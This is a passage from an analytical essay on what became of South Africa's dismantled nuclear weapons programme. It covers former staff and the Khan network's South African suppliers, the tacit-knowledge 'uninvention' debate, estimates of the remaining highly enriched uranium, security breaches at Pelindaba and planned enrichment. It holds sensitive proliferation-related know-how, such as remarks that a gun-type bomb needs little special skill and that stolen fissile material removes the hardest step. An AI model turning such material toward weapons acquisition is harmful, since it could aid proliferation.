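Buys found no former weapons worker who had taken part in illicit nuclear trade. He calls this surprising, given how high he had rated the risk. He suggests that strict laws, careful vetting, broadly Western political loyalties and need-to-know rules kept staff from doing so.

There also seems to have been little foreign demand for their skills. Only four respondents said they had received nuclear or arms-related job offers from abroad, and Buys did not investigate what those jobs were. One respondent was approached while overseas and did not report it at the time. Another knew of somebody who "had a contact in Syria".

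The survey is good evidence about ordinary matters such as pay and unemployment, which people have little reason to lie about, but weak evidence about crime. The questionnaire had questions about foreign job offers and work overseas but none about whether anybody had sold information, and anyone who had broken the secrecy laws could lie or decline to reply.

Even if everybody was honest, Buys's sample of 118 people could have missed anyone who sold secrets. If four of the 400 former staff had sold secrets and he had drawn his sample at random, there would still be about a one in four chance that it included none of them. If there had been only one seller, the chance of missing that person would be about 70%.

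People who had moved abroad were especially easy to miss, because the list contained only one overseas address. About 11% of respondents had worked overseas, and respondents named six colleagues outside the sample who had also done so. Buys warns that many others may still have been abroad.

Other sources contain no known cases, which is somewhat more reassuring. Foreign intelligence services, journalists and prosecutors all had reasons to look for South African bomb-makers, especially after 2003, when Libya gave up its weapons programme and its suppliers were exposed. Some of those suppliers were South African, but they were not the people Buys had surveyed.

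### The Libyan order

A.Q. Khan stole centrifuge technology from the Netherlands in 1974 and used it to build Pakistan's enrichment programme, buying what Pakistan could not make from a network of mostly European suppliers. Once Pakistan could make its own centrifuges, he used the network to sell to other countries. South African firms supplied it in both phases. According to NTI, South African investigators revealed in 2004 that Krisch Engineering had provided nuclear equipment to Pakistan from 1986 to 1995. They also found that Krisch and Tradefin Engineering had supplied centrifuge equipment for Libya from 1999 to 2003.

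In 2004, police arrested Wisser, a German, and Geiges, a Swiss, both permanent residents of South Africa with long associations with Krisch. Prosecutors charged them with trying to procure centrifuge equipment for Libya. The University of Pretoria study names them as accomplices of Johan Meyer, a South African. NTI reports that the state successfully prosecuted some members of the ring, while others cooperated to avoid or reduce their punishment. Such deals help break up smuggling rings, but they usually mean that less of the evidence is tested in open court.

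Meyer had the clearest link to the state's nuclear work. He worked for UCOR until he resigned in 1980, then started his own business, which supplied UCOR with process piping for its enrichment plants. Krisch's link was weaker. A state witness said the company had imported equipment for South Africa's nuclear programme in the 1980s, which would make it one of the firms that helped the country get around sanctions. Buys found no evidence that any of the three men had worked on the weapons.

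Meyer's experience matched what Libya needed. The Y-Plant did not use centrifuges, but any plant that enriches uranium hexafluoride needs leak-tight pipework to carry the gas, which is corrosive and reacts with moisture in the air. Citing a history of nuclear proliferation, Kelley writes that the Khan network used former Pelindaba staff to build equipment for handling this gas in Libya. He also says that "many South Africans" joined Khan's efforts, but names none.

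Meyer left his state job nine years before the weapons programme ended, and Krisch began supplying Pakistan in 1986, while the Circle was still building bombs. These dates do not fit the common fear that unemployed bomb-makers would sell their skills to survive. Better severance would have been fairer to the weapons staff but would not have stopped this ring.

### The magnets

The magnets the Circle was making in 1993 are the only suggested link between the former weapons plant itself and Khan. They were powerful samarium-cobalt rings, and Kelley believes they were probably meant for centrifuges, which use magnets to support the rotor.

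Kelley has good evidence for that part. An Advena sales brochure from 1993 advertised magnets well above the strength at which the United Nations restricted exports to Iraq. South Africa's own centrifuge programme, for which Somchem was making carbon-fibre rotors, could have used them. Kelley says the Circle's engineers had little idea what the magnets were for, which is believable because the programme told people so little.

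The evidence linking the Circle to Khan is much weaker. Kelley says, based on interviews he conducted in 2004, that a private company bought the magnet technology when the weapons programme broke up, and that the technology later went back to the AEC. In about 1999 the AEC formed a company with a German firm, Tridelta Magnets, and the new company bought a magnet plant near Somchem. Kelley writes that Tridelta had earlier been linked to supplying centrifuge magnets to Khan, but his source is a newsletter from a German environmental group. The joint company briefly employed 100 people and went into liquidation in 2000. Kelley found no record of what happened to its assets.

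He also writes that people and equipment from the magnet project "were marketed to" the Khan network. He doesn't say who offered them or whether anyone accepted.

The timing is suggestive, since Libya's orders to South African firms began in the same year as the joint company. But Kelley cites no order, shipment or payment, and no magnet from Libya that anyone has traced to South Africa, even though inspectors had access to Libya's equipment after it gave up its programme. Samarium–cobalt magnets also have many ordinary uses, such as in electric motors, and a plant desperate for customers had good commercial reasons to make them. An openly printed brochure doesn't suggest smuggling, though it would have made the magnets easy for a smuggler to find.

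The Circle probably made magnets suitable for centrifuges, but no one has proved that any of them, or the people who made them, helped Khan. Kelley says only that the work "may have" benefited the network. The IAEA could perhaps have settled the question in 1993 by asking who was buying the magnets. By 2004, when it took an interest, the remnants of the centrifuge programme had disappeared.

### Which skills moved

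No public evidence shows that anyone took nuclear weapons skills from South Africa to another country's programme. The closest case is an AEC employee who defected to the United States in the late 1970s and told American intelligence about the work on nuclear explosives, but the United States did not need South African bomb designs. Most of the weapons staff whom Buys could trace stayed in South Africa, and many remained with the AEC or the arms industry.

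Enrichment engineering skills did spread, as Meyer's well-documented case shows, and Kelley's account suggests that other former Pelindaba staff were involved. Ordinary precision manufacturing skills spread most widely, nearly always legally, as machinists and engineers found jobs in other factories. If the magnets did reach Khan, they count as ordinary manufacturing, because making them takes skill with metal powders and a press but no knowledge of how a bomb works.

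This pattern arose because Libya lacked enriched uranium, and making it takes thousands of well-made industrial parts. Khan himself had supplied the bomb drawings that inspectors later found in Libya. A contractor who could build reliable pipework was therefore more useful to him than a physicist who could calculate the yield of a gun-type weapon.

In assessing risk, Buys gives the most weight to people who knew how weapons were designed and produced, and secrecy laws and clearances protect the same kind of knowledge. Engineers with more ordinary skills are much harder to keep track of. According to the investigators, Krisch was still supplying Pakistan in 1993, when the inspectors were touring the Circle under an agreement not to ask about foreign suppliers.

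## Whether weapons knowledge fades when work stops

Someone who left South Africa's weapons programme in 1991 at 37, the average leaving age in the Pretoria survey, would be about 72 today. As far as outsiders can tell, the programme's former staff have trained no successors. If they had skills that nobody wrote down, that part of the capability will disappear when they die, without any inspector having to find or destroy it.

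Many specialists doubt that weapons knowledge can fade when work stops. A group of prominent American scholars compared nuclear weapons to fire, a discovery that nobody can undo. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that this view is too simple. Both worked on the sociology of science and technology at the University of Edinburgh. MacKenzie (1996) reprinted the article almost unchanged in *Knowing Machines*.

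### What uninventing a weapon would mean

Explicit knowledge is whatever people can put into words, diagrams or computer files for others to copy. Tacit knowledge is what they can't fully write down, such as how to ride a bicycle. The idea comes from the chemist Michael Polanyi, who observed that "we can know more than we can tell". Dennis writes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article for a CIA journal, that Polanyi also had a political purpose. Polanyi feared government control of research and argued that no state could take possession of such personal knowledge.

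MacKenzie and Spinardi start from the premise that designing and building nuclear weapons depends on physics and on tacit knowledge, which people pass on by working side by side and lose if they stop practising. So if all design and production stopped for long enough (they suggest two generations), the last people with the skill would die without successors. The drawings would survive, but a new team could not build a weapon from them alone. It would have to work out what they leave out, perhaps with as much trial and error as the first team, and might end up with a different weapon.

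In that limited sense, nuclear weapons would have been uninvented, although people would still know about nuclear fission and know that a bomb is possible. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare the situation to Stone Age toolmaking. Modern archaeologists believe they have recovered the lost skill of shaping flint, but they had no instructions to follow, and they can't be sure they do it the way their ancestors did.

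Hardly anyone would dispute that skills decay without practice. Most of the article is about the disputed first premise, that building a bomb takes much tacit knowledge.

### What the designers said

The scientists who started the American bomb project expected it to be fairly easy. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that about six theorists could probably solve the theoretical problems. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because he thought building the bomb would be easy once there was enough plutonium. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including five secretaries, but less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000.

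Some of this growth had nothing to do with tacit knowledge. For example, Los Alamos took on the job of purifying plutonium. Its worst crisis came in 1944, when its scientists discovered that plutonium from reactors gave off too many stray neutrons to work in a gun-type bomb, a fact that anyone could write down once it had been measured.

But much of the extra work was craft. The physicists had assumed they could buy a suitable gun from the army or navy, but they had to design most of it themselves. Their early work on implosion was too mathematical, and much of their physical understanding came from conversations with Geoffrey Taylor, a British expert on fluid motion with decades of experience. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in The Independent, in a summary of their article, that technological skill had turned out to matter as much as knowledge of nuclear physics.

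MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the weapons laboratories. By the 1980s the designers had computer models of 100,000 to a million lines of code, but even with these, explicit knowledge was not enough. One designer said the models accounted for 95% of the physics at best, and sometimes only 50%. Designers considered a forecast of a bomb's explosive power "pretty good" if it came within 25% of the result. They relied on what they called judgement, a feel for which parts of a model to trust. One had tried to write this down in a classified textbook and given up. A new recruit took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. Estimates of the number of good designers in the whole country in the late 1980s ranged from about 50 to 70.

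Some of this knowledge was spread across several workplaces. Factories regularly found small nicks and scratches on parts and asked designers at the laboratories to judge whether the damage mattered. At Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, designers handled 150 to 200 of these requests a month for each weapon system. A country could keep all its designers and still lose part of this knowledge if the factories closed.

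The designers had a motive to stress the importance of judgement. Many opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and the best argument for testing was that computer models could not replace it. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore looked for people with the opposite interest. The minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. Nor did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to promote their own software. This is a good check, though people who work in the same laboratory may share a flattering view of its skills whatever they think of test bans. Spinardi later wrote in *Nuclear Weapons Experts* (1998) that the importance of tacit knowledge is always open to debate, and that people's positions tend to follow their interests.

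A more serious limit is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on advanced weapons. American designers had spent decades making bombs smaller and lighter, until some were "near the cliff", where a slight error could ruin the result. Everyone agreed that such weapons needed experienced judgement. But MacKenzie and Spinardi also quote the view that much of the physics of larger, more basic designs is "quite forgiving".

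### What copying a bomb involved

If drawings were enough, countries that had them should have built bombs quickly. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare the known programmes:

| Country | Work began | First test or weapon | Years | Help with the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None to copy |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Stolen description of an American bomb |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
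| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | A few papers left by Soviet advisers |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 | 8 | Uncertain |

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for Moscow, gave the Soviet Union a detailed diagram and description of the American bomb. The Soviet team decided to copy it because that seemed safer than using its own design. When the team's leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people, officials questioned why he needed so many, but he eventually needed several times that number. He later said that his team had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments.

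Besides documents, Britain had more than twenty members of its wartime mission who had worked at Los Alamos, and some of them wrote a manual from memory. In 1944 British planners expected reactors and weapons together to need fewer than 400 staff. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on weapons. The British too had meant to copy the American bomb, but they changed the design twice.

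Most of the programmes in this comparison also had to build reactors or enrichment plants, and a country that spends five years producing plutonium has no reason to finish its bomb design in two. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that they can't separate design time from the time spent producing plutonium or enriched uranium, so the table can't show how long the design work took.

They cite Livermore as a case where a lack of material was not the problem. When the laboratory opened in 1952, it could use American fissile material and the papers from Los Alamos, but its first two bombs failed, one so badly that it left its test tower standing. These failures may show only that new designs are risky, because Livermore had deliberately avoided copying Los Alamos and had tried an unfamiliar bomb material.

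Pakistan is a better test. According to American officials, China gave Pakistan the design of a bomb that China had tested successfully, and Pakistan still needed several years to master it. Dennis also cites press reports that China supplied enough HEU for two bombs in 1982. If both claims are true, Pakistan had the design and some of the material and still couldn't build a bomb quickly. This is probably the best evidence for the thesis from any of the later programmes, but it rests on anonymous officials and news reports.

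MacKenzie and Spinardi report two facts that count against their own argument. Up to 1995, every country's first nuclear test seems to have worked. If judgement learned from earlier tests were essential, at least one beginner should have failed. Also, three of the four countries that built a hydrogen bomb after the United States moved from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb faster than it had, so tacit knowledge may matter less after the first bomb.

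### Three physicists and a library

In the 1960s, Livermore secretly tested whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could produce a credible weapon design from unclassified sources, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, which quotes declassified papers. The test was called the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country to get the bomb. Livermore picked three physicists because they knew so little about nuclear weapons. They already had doctorates, although the headline calls them students, and they produced a credible design.

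The three succeeded without an experienced designer to learn from, which counts against the view that bomb design takes a ten-year apprenticeship. Their success fits the designers' testimony only if the apprenticeship is needed for advanced weapons and a trained physicist can design a basic one without it.

But the experiment tested only whether people could produce a design on paper. The three did not have to obtain fissile material, which had taken most of the Soviet Union's and Britain's effort. No machinist had to make a part from their drawings and discover what was missing. The three also didn't have to recruit, pay and coordinate hundreds of specialists in secret. The people who judged the design credible were presumably Livermore's own experts. A small country working alone would have nobody to check whether its design was any good.

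MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that having an idea for a bomb on paper is not the same as having built one. They accept that undergraduates at Princeton and MIT had drafted roughly workable designs, as had new scientists at the weapons laboratories while waiting for their security clearances. But they point out that Los Alamos had the essential idea of the bomb in April 1943, when the physicist Robert Serber explained it to the first recruits in five lectures, and still needed more than two years and thousands of people to make one. In their view, the Nth Country physicists had repeated the part of the work that was never the main obstacle.

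That is a good reply to anyone who thinks published information is enough to build a bomb. But it places the tacit knowledge in metalwork, explosives and electronics rather than in design. Workers learn many of those skills in ordinary industries, and can still learn them there after a weapons programme ends. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept this. They name nuclear power as the most important outside source of relevant skill, followed by the conventional arms industry, where engineers learn to shape explosions for anti-tank weapons.

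MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that a crude bomb might need much less skill. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that a small group with stolen fissile material could make one using published information and ordinary equipment. He later co-wrote a more cautious analysis, concluding that the group would need experts in several separate fields and people with experience of handling the materials. MacKenzie and Spinardi prefer the later view, but say nobody can rule out the earlier one because nobody is known to have tried.

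### Slower, but not stopped

Dennis makes the more modest claim that a programme without tacit knowledge fails more often at first, costs more and takes longer, but doesn't stop. He calls the lack of this knowledge a "show slower". He thinks the delay is useful mainly because it gives other governments time to apply pressure.

Iraq is MacKenzie and Spinardi's main example of a country that bought equipment but lacked the skill to use it. It started in the mid-1970s and spent heavily on foreign technology, but still had no bomb when war broke out in 1991, which they blame on a shortage of skilled people. But Israel had bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, and Iraq never managed to enrich enough uranium, so its failure is weaker evidence about bomb design than they suggest. Dennis similarly doubts that anyone in Libya could have used the complete bomb-making kit that Khan had apparently promised.

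These countries had never built a bomb. A country that has built one knows that it can be done and which methods work, and this can save it a lot of time. The Soviet Union had only a small research project until the American bombs of 1945 proved that such a weapon would work, and Stalin then gave the project top priority. Because Los Alamos had shown that both uranium and plutonium bombs would work, Soviet scientists could safely concentrate on plutonium at first.

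Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* quotes a warning from Christopher Ford, a former American official, that weapons design can be "terribly hard to re-learn" after a long absence. Ford was discussing virtual deterrence, a proposal for countries to give up their weapons but deter each other with the ability to rebuild them. He allowed that the writer Jonathan Schell may be right that nobody can erase this knowledge from the world. Both can be true, because a country may have nobody left who can build a bomb even if everything written about bombs survives.

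Better machines, however, reduce the need for such skills. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine that does the job. The same thing has happened to some of the skills behind nuclear weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi noted in 1995 that anyone could cheaply buy a computer as fast as those the weapons laboratories had used in the early 1970s.

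During a long pause, skilled people die, but the tools that reduce the need for their skill get better and cheaper. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought Iraq's experience showed that bought technology was not enough. That was a fair conclusion about 1980s technology, but it is weak evidence about what a country could do with today's machine tools and software.

### An accidental trial in the United States

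The United States last tested a nuclear weapon in 1992 and has since tried to keep the ability to test again. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie 2023) uses this case to study what happens when work stops. A 1993 presidential order required the government to be able to conduct a test within 24 to 36 months. To meet this requirement, the laboratories kept staff at the Nevada test site, ran training exercises and maintained a list of retired specialists who could be called back.

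It doesn't seem to have worked. Ritchie cites a 2021 study by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which concluded that the country would struggle to meet the deadline. The test teams had dispersed, their first-hand knowledge had faded and most of the equipment had fallen into disuse. Another analyst counted 15 specialties that a test would require. John Hopkins, a retired associate director of Los Alamos, said that the process would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed". MacKenzie and Spinardi had predicted almost exactly the same for the bomb itself.

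This is strong evidence that skills fade, because the United States had more money and more reason to preserve them than a disarmed country would. But people who warn that a capability is decaying are often asking for money to restore it. The official planning figures are also less alarming for simple tests. In 2017 the Department of Energy allowed 24 to 36 months for a test with full instruments, but only six to ten months for a simple one with some of the usual rules waived. The ability to do a complicated test properly seems to have faded most.

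The designers lost their main way of learning when they could no longer test weapons. Gusterson (2005), an anthropologist who had studied the Livermore laboratory, described older scientists training younger ones to look after existing weapons. Even a new glue in an ageing weapon could frighten a design team. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) has devoted an issue of its magazine to how it preserves, protects and shares knowledge, including new ways of teaching weapons work. This effort suggests that the laboratory does not believe documents alone are enough to preserve that knowledge.

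Ritchie describes a nuclear weapons programme as a system of materials, skills, institutions and shared beliefs, such as that the bomb keeps a country safe or makes it important. All of these need constant upkeep. Somebody has to fund the laboratories, train recruits and persuade politicians that the weapons matter. In the 1990s the American programme received too little of this upkeep. Ambitious officers saw little future in nuclear careers, factories closed over safety and pollution, and senior officials lost interest. Congress and the government then spent heavily to reverse the decline. Benjamin Sims of Los Alamos and Christopher Henke call this work "sociotechnical repair", and Ritchie cites them to show how much effort it takes just to keep old warheads as they are.

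For Ritchie, disarmament means taking such a system apart. He borrows a distinction between weak and strong decline from Koretsky, who studies how technologies disappear. In weak decline, a country stops making something but keeps most of what it would need to start again. In strong decline, the parts have decayed and are very hard to bring back together. A country can make rebuilding slower and less attractive, but it cannot guarantee that it will never rebuild, and Ritchie thinks a determined one would probably succeed.

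Ritchie's framework improves on the uninvention thesis because it doesn't depend on anyone forgetting anything. *Not Stuck With Nuclear Weapons*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, makes the same point more simply: people can abandon a bad idea even though it is still written down. But Ritchie offers no way to weigh one part of the system against another. A country where the bomb is despised and the laboratories are empty may still have enough weapon-grade uranium for several bombs, and it isn't clear whether his framework would count this as strong or weak decline. His main example is a country that never disarmed, and he accepts that his analysis is speculative.

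Dennis also shows that South Africa gave the bomb-makers it laid off little more than severance pay and left their knowledge to fade on its own. By contrast, after the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped pay for research centres in Moscow and Kyiv that gave former weapons scientists civilian work. These programmes did not reach everyone, and he writes that Iran appears to have hired a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach its engineers.

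### Why the thesis is weakest for South Africa

The gun-type bomb is the simplest kind, and South Africa's experience suggests that designing one takes little special knowledge. The AEC's small team had its first device ready two years before there was enough uranium for it. About 20 people built the later devices at the Circle, while Britain needed more than 1,000 for its weapons work. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves name South Africa as a possible exception when they ask whether other countries' programmes were larger and more laborious than necessary.

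The Americans did not test their gun-type bomb before they dropped it on Hiroshima. Dennis says this was because they did not have enough U-235 for a second one, so the lack of a test doesn't prove that they were confident. But the bomb worked, without any of the test experience that later designers considered essential.

Armscor's experience after 1979 fits the thesis better. It inherited a finished device from another South African organisation, but few of the people who had made it, and it took eight years to produce a model that met its own standards. Some of the delay arose because Armscor wanted a bomb that an aircraft could carry and nobody was in a great hurry. But much of the work went into safety and reliability, where designers say they depend most on judgement.

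A future government could skip that work and accept something like the 1979 device if it only wanted a bomb that would probably explode. Losing the old engineers' skill would therefore make a new bomb less safe and less reliable, but it probably wouldn't prevent one.

The loss matters more for advanced weapons. Some of South Africa's studies of implosion and boosting survived the shredding and could give a new programme a head start. The American designers' experience suggests that the head start may be small for boosting, which they found harder to predict from theory than anything else and learned to do by testing. South Africa never built a boosted weapon, so its studies were written by people who had not yet acquired the skill. Implosion is less reassuring, because engineers can learn some of the necessary skills by working with conventional explosives, and the inspectors left Somchem's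 test equipment in place.

MacKenzie and Spinardi's thesis may fit enrichment best, although they wrote mainly about weapon design. Inspectors in the early 1990s had many thousands of the Y-Plant's records but still needed its staff to explain how it lost uranium. A new team rebuilding the plant from its records, with no former staff to ask, would have to reinvent much of it. But a country needs to relearn enrichment only if it has no weapon-grade uranium left, and South Africa kept the uranium from its bombs.

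## What South Africa kept, and how long rebuilding would take

The uranium from South Africa's seven bomb cores ended up as metal billets in a vault at Pelindaba. The SAFARI-1 research reactor there later burned part of it as fuel, and the rest is still in the country. The government has never published the quantity and does not take part in the voluntary scheme through which some countries declare their civilian highly enriched uranium, so outsiders have to estimate it.

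### How much is left

In *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa*, Albright (2015) estimated that South Africa had 700 to 750 kilograms of HEU at the end of 2014. More than half of it had been inside the reactor, either as fuel or as targets, which are pieces of uranium irradiated to make medical isotopes. The most useful part for a weapon was the 220 to 250 kilograms of fresh HEU, which had never been in a reactor and contained about 80% or 90% U-235.

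According to Albright, the Y-Plant made about 990 kilograms of HEU with an average U-235 content of 68%. The weapons programme received 478 kilograms and used 385 kilograms in the seven cores, an average of 55 kilograms each. The AEC mixed about 170 kilograms into LEU for power-reactor fuel, partly because by the late 1980s it had more HEU than the weapons needed. Just over 800 kilograms remained when South Africa joined the NPT.

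He then split the weapons uranium into grades. It averaged 87.4% U-235 and clustered around 80% and 90%. If x is the quantity at 80% and y the quantity at 90%, both in kilograms, then:

x + y = 478

0.80x + 0.90y = 0.874 × 478

This gives about 124 kilograms at 80% and 354 kilograms at 90%.

SAFARI-1 ran on 90% enriched fuel from 1994 to 2009. It produced about 72,900 megawatt-days of heat in those years and used about 1.25 grams of U-235 for each, or 91 kilograms in total. That was about 45% of the U-235 in the fuel, so the fuel must have started with about 202 kilograms of U-235, or 225 kilograms of 90% enriched uranium. Subtracting that from 354 kilograms leaves 129 kilograms. The reactor did not use the 80% enriched material as fuel, so most of those 124 kilograms should also remain, although the AEC's successor, the South African Nuclear Energy Corporation (Necsa), may have diluted up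 to about 30 kilograms of it to make targets.

Albright could check the reactor figures against manufacturing data. The figures imply that the country made about 930 fuel elements and control rods, and the manufacturing data indicated 900 to 950. He had no comparable check for the targets. His total of 185 to 315 kilograms relies on rough yearly quantities based on interviews with an American official. The targets contained only 45% U-235, so this uncertainty hardly affects the estimate of the material best suited to a bomb.

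The fresh uranium enriched to 80% and 90% is enough for about four cores of the size South Africa used, and equals about eight of the IAEA's significant quantities.

Published figures for the stock range from 220 to more than 800 kilograms, mostly because they count different things. The news site IOL reported that the United States wanted 220 kilograms, which is close to Albright's minimum for the fresh high-grade uranium alone. Albright's total is 815 to 835 kilograms if he counts the fuel at its weight before it entered the reactor. Fission destroyed about 90 kilograms of U-235, and subtracting that leaves 725 to 745 kilograms. He widened that range to allow for other uncertainties.

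The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Civilian HEU Reduction and Elimination Resource Collection* (2019) cites an earlier estimate by Albright and a colleague of 610 to 760 kilograms at the end of 2003. The minimum estimated for eleven years later is higher, even though South Africa had used more HEU by then and couldn't make any. Blending seems to explain the difference. The earlier estimate subtracted about 150 kilograms of blended HEU from the 800 that South Africa had declared, but by Albright's later account, the 800 kilograms were what remained after the blending.

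The starting figure has also changed. South Africa stated in 1991 that the Y-Plant had made about 921 kilograms, but another 70 or so were added later through finds in scrap and filters and through revised measurements. Albright left out further small amounts recovered from the waste drums.

Officials confirm that the uranium is there but do not say how much. In 2024 the energy minister, Gwede Mantashe, said that South Africa still had HEU and had declared it to the IAEA, and that the enrichment level was classified, according to Bloomberg's *South Africa Still Owns Highly Enriched Uranium, Netwerk24 Says* (2024). A parliamentary reply on the People's Assembly website adds that Necsa had neither diluted the material nor sent it to the United States, and that the IAEA monitored it around the clock through a remote link to Vienna and made both announced and unannounced visits.

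That reply and the end of civilian HEU use in 2017 suggest that Albright's figure for the fresh high-grade uranium is still about right. The stock can hardly have shrunk unless Necsa diluted some of it for targets in the last few years that HEU targets were used.

### What the uranium was for

For about 25 years South Africa had a good civilian reason to keep its HEU. The SAFARI-1 reactor was designed by Americans to run on weapon-grade fuel, and after the United States stopped supplying that fuel in the 1970s, South Africa had to make its own. From about 1981 the reactor ran on 45% enriched uranium at roughly a quarter of its full power. In 1994 it returned to full power on 90% enriched fuel, using some of the uranium from the dismantled bombs to produce medical isotopes.

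The medical product is molybdenum-99, which decays into technetium-99m, the isotope hospitals use most in diagnostic scans. Molybdenum-99 is one of the fragments produced when neutrons from the reactor split U-235 in the targets. South African sales grew quickly in the 1990s. In the late 2000s, when large reactors elsewhere shut for repairs, SAFARI-1 at one point supplied about 20% to 25% of world demand.

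Necsa switched to LEU in two steps, starting with the reactor's fuel, which it converted by 2009. Washington welcomed the fuel conversion as a non-proliferation measure, but Albright reports that senior South African officials argued for it partly because it would save HEU for the more profitable isotope business. In 2005 a Necsa official said that all the remaining HEU would go into targets for isotope production.

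In 2010 the United States gave Necsa's isotope company $25 million to help convert the targets as well. The first large-scale shipment of molybdenum-99 made with LEU and approved for patients reached the United States that December. Conversion took until August 2017 because regulators in some customer countries were slow to license the new product. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, South Africa has since had practically no civilian use for HEU.

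### Why Pretoria would not give it up

The United States has repeatedly asked for the uranium. According to the Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative news organisation cited by IOL, President Obama had pressed President Zuma since 2011 to hand over the 220 kilograms. A South African official refused at a press conference in Pretoria, saying that giving up the material would amount to admitting that the country could not be "a safe custodian of the technology for peaceful means".

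South Africa also regards the stock as a strategic national asset and uses it as a bargaining chip. At a 2006 symposium in Norway, South Africa's Abdul Samad Minty linked the removal of civilian HEU to the much larger military surplus of the nuclear-armed states. At the nuclear security summits of 2012 and 2016, the government again tied its cooperation on civilian HEU to disarmament by others.

The complaint about fairness has some merit. The NPT does not forbid members to own weapon-grade uranium under safeguards, and the countries asking South Africa to give up a few hundred kilograms have kept far more. But the stock is poor leverage for disarmament. It has been in storage for more than thirty years, and there is little sign that any nuclear-armed state has disarmed in return for its removal.

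The practical case for keeping the fresh HEU is weaker still. If Necsa diluted it with natural uranium to just under 20%, it would get about a tonne of LEU. In 2012 the United States approved the export of 975 kilograms of almost the same material to South Africa for SAFARI-1. The country was importing what it could have made from its old bombs without enriching anything. Albright thinks South Africa would do better to avoid the cost of dilution and sell or barter the HEU to the United States or France for LEU.

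In August 2011 South Africa did return 6.3 kilograms of US-supplied HEU, contained in spent fuel, to the United States. World Nuclear News' *US-origin HEU returned from South Africa* describes the shipment as a milestone in SAFARI-1's conversion. Stott warned in *The Return of South Africa's Highly Enriched Uranium to the US* that the announcement needed important caveats. The most obvious is that the shipment was less than 1% of the total stock and included none of the uranium from the Y-Plant. An American official expected another 770 spent fuel elements, made from South African uranium, to follow in 2012 and 2013, but they had not left by late 2014.

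Other countries have given up such material. In 1994, in an operation called Project Sapphire, Kazakhstan let the United States quietly fly out about 600 kilograms of HEU in return for aid. Iraq and Libya had less choice. Inspectors removed tonnes of nuclear material from Iraq after the 1991 war, and the Americans took even a single storage cylinder of uranium hexafluoride from Libya. Kelley says the second phase of any denuclearisation is to remove the material as quickly and safely as possible. South Africa skipped that phase because other governments trusted it. The IAEA had no say in this, since its rules allow any country that complies with its safeguards agreement to hold weapon-grade uranium.

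Trust in a government's intentions does nothing to stop thieves. In November 2007 four armed men raided an emergency control centre at Pelindaba, reportedly to steal computers. There had already been a theft at the site in 2005, after which Necsa improved security. An IAEA team reviewed the site and reportedly found no evidence that the attackers had threatened the sensitive nuclear areas. (The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies dates this review to January 2007, ten months before the raid it examined, so the year is probably a slip.)

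The intruders could plausibly have been after computers, and nobody seems to have got near the vault. But they were armed, and the site held enough highly enriched uranium for several bombs. Anyone who stole it would skip the hardest part of making a weapon. Matthew Bunn, a Harvard specialist in nuclear security, criticised South Africa for delaying a design basis threat, the official description of the attackers that a site's defences must be able to defeat. He reported in 2010 that the government had privately agreed to work with others on improving security. There was another breach in April 2012. The official who called South Africa a safe custodian was right that no highly enriched uranium is known to have gone missing, but the country's security record is not good enough to settle whether the material is safe there.

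### The enrichment plants, past and planned

The Y-Plant closed in 1990, and the AEC shut the Z-Plant, which made fuel for Koeberg, in 1995. The AEC had also worked since the 1980s on laser enrichment, which uses light tuned to affect only one uranium isotope, but abandoned it in the late 1990s. By 2019 South Africa had no enrichment capability, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

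That may change. A private company, Quantum Leap Energy, plans to enrich uranium with Necsa at Pelindaba. Its American parent, ASP Isotopes (2026), announced in February that Quantum Leap and Necsa had signed an agreement on the siting, design, construction and operation of a plant there. World Nuclear News' *Joint venture to produce HALEU in South Africa* (2026) reports that in October they reached a binding outline agreement for a joint venture, of which Quantum Leap would own about 80% and Necsa about 20%.

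The product would be high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which contains between 5% and 20% U-235 and is meant for new kinds of reactor. TerraPower, an American reactor developer, expects to buy it. The company would help pay for the plant and take its entire output for ten years, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower plans to invest in South African HALEU laser enrichment technology*.

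ASP Isotopes traces its origins to the South African enrichment programme of the 1980s. One of its two methods separates gases aerodynamically, as the Y-Plant did, but works best for lighter elements. The other uses lasers. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the company already runs a laser facility in Pretoria, where it refines ytterbium-176 for cancer treatment. Although the state's weapons programme ended in 1989, some of the enrichment expertise around it seems to have passed into commercial use. This fits the pattern among former staff, whose industrial skills spread more widely than their knowledge of weapons.

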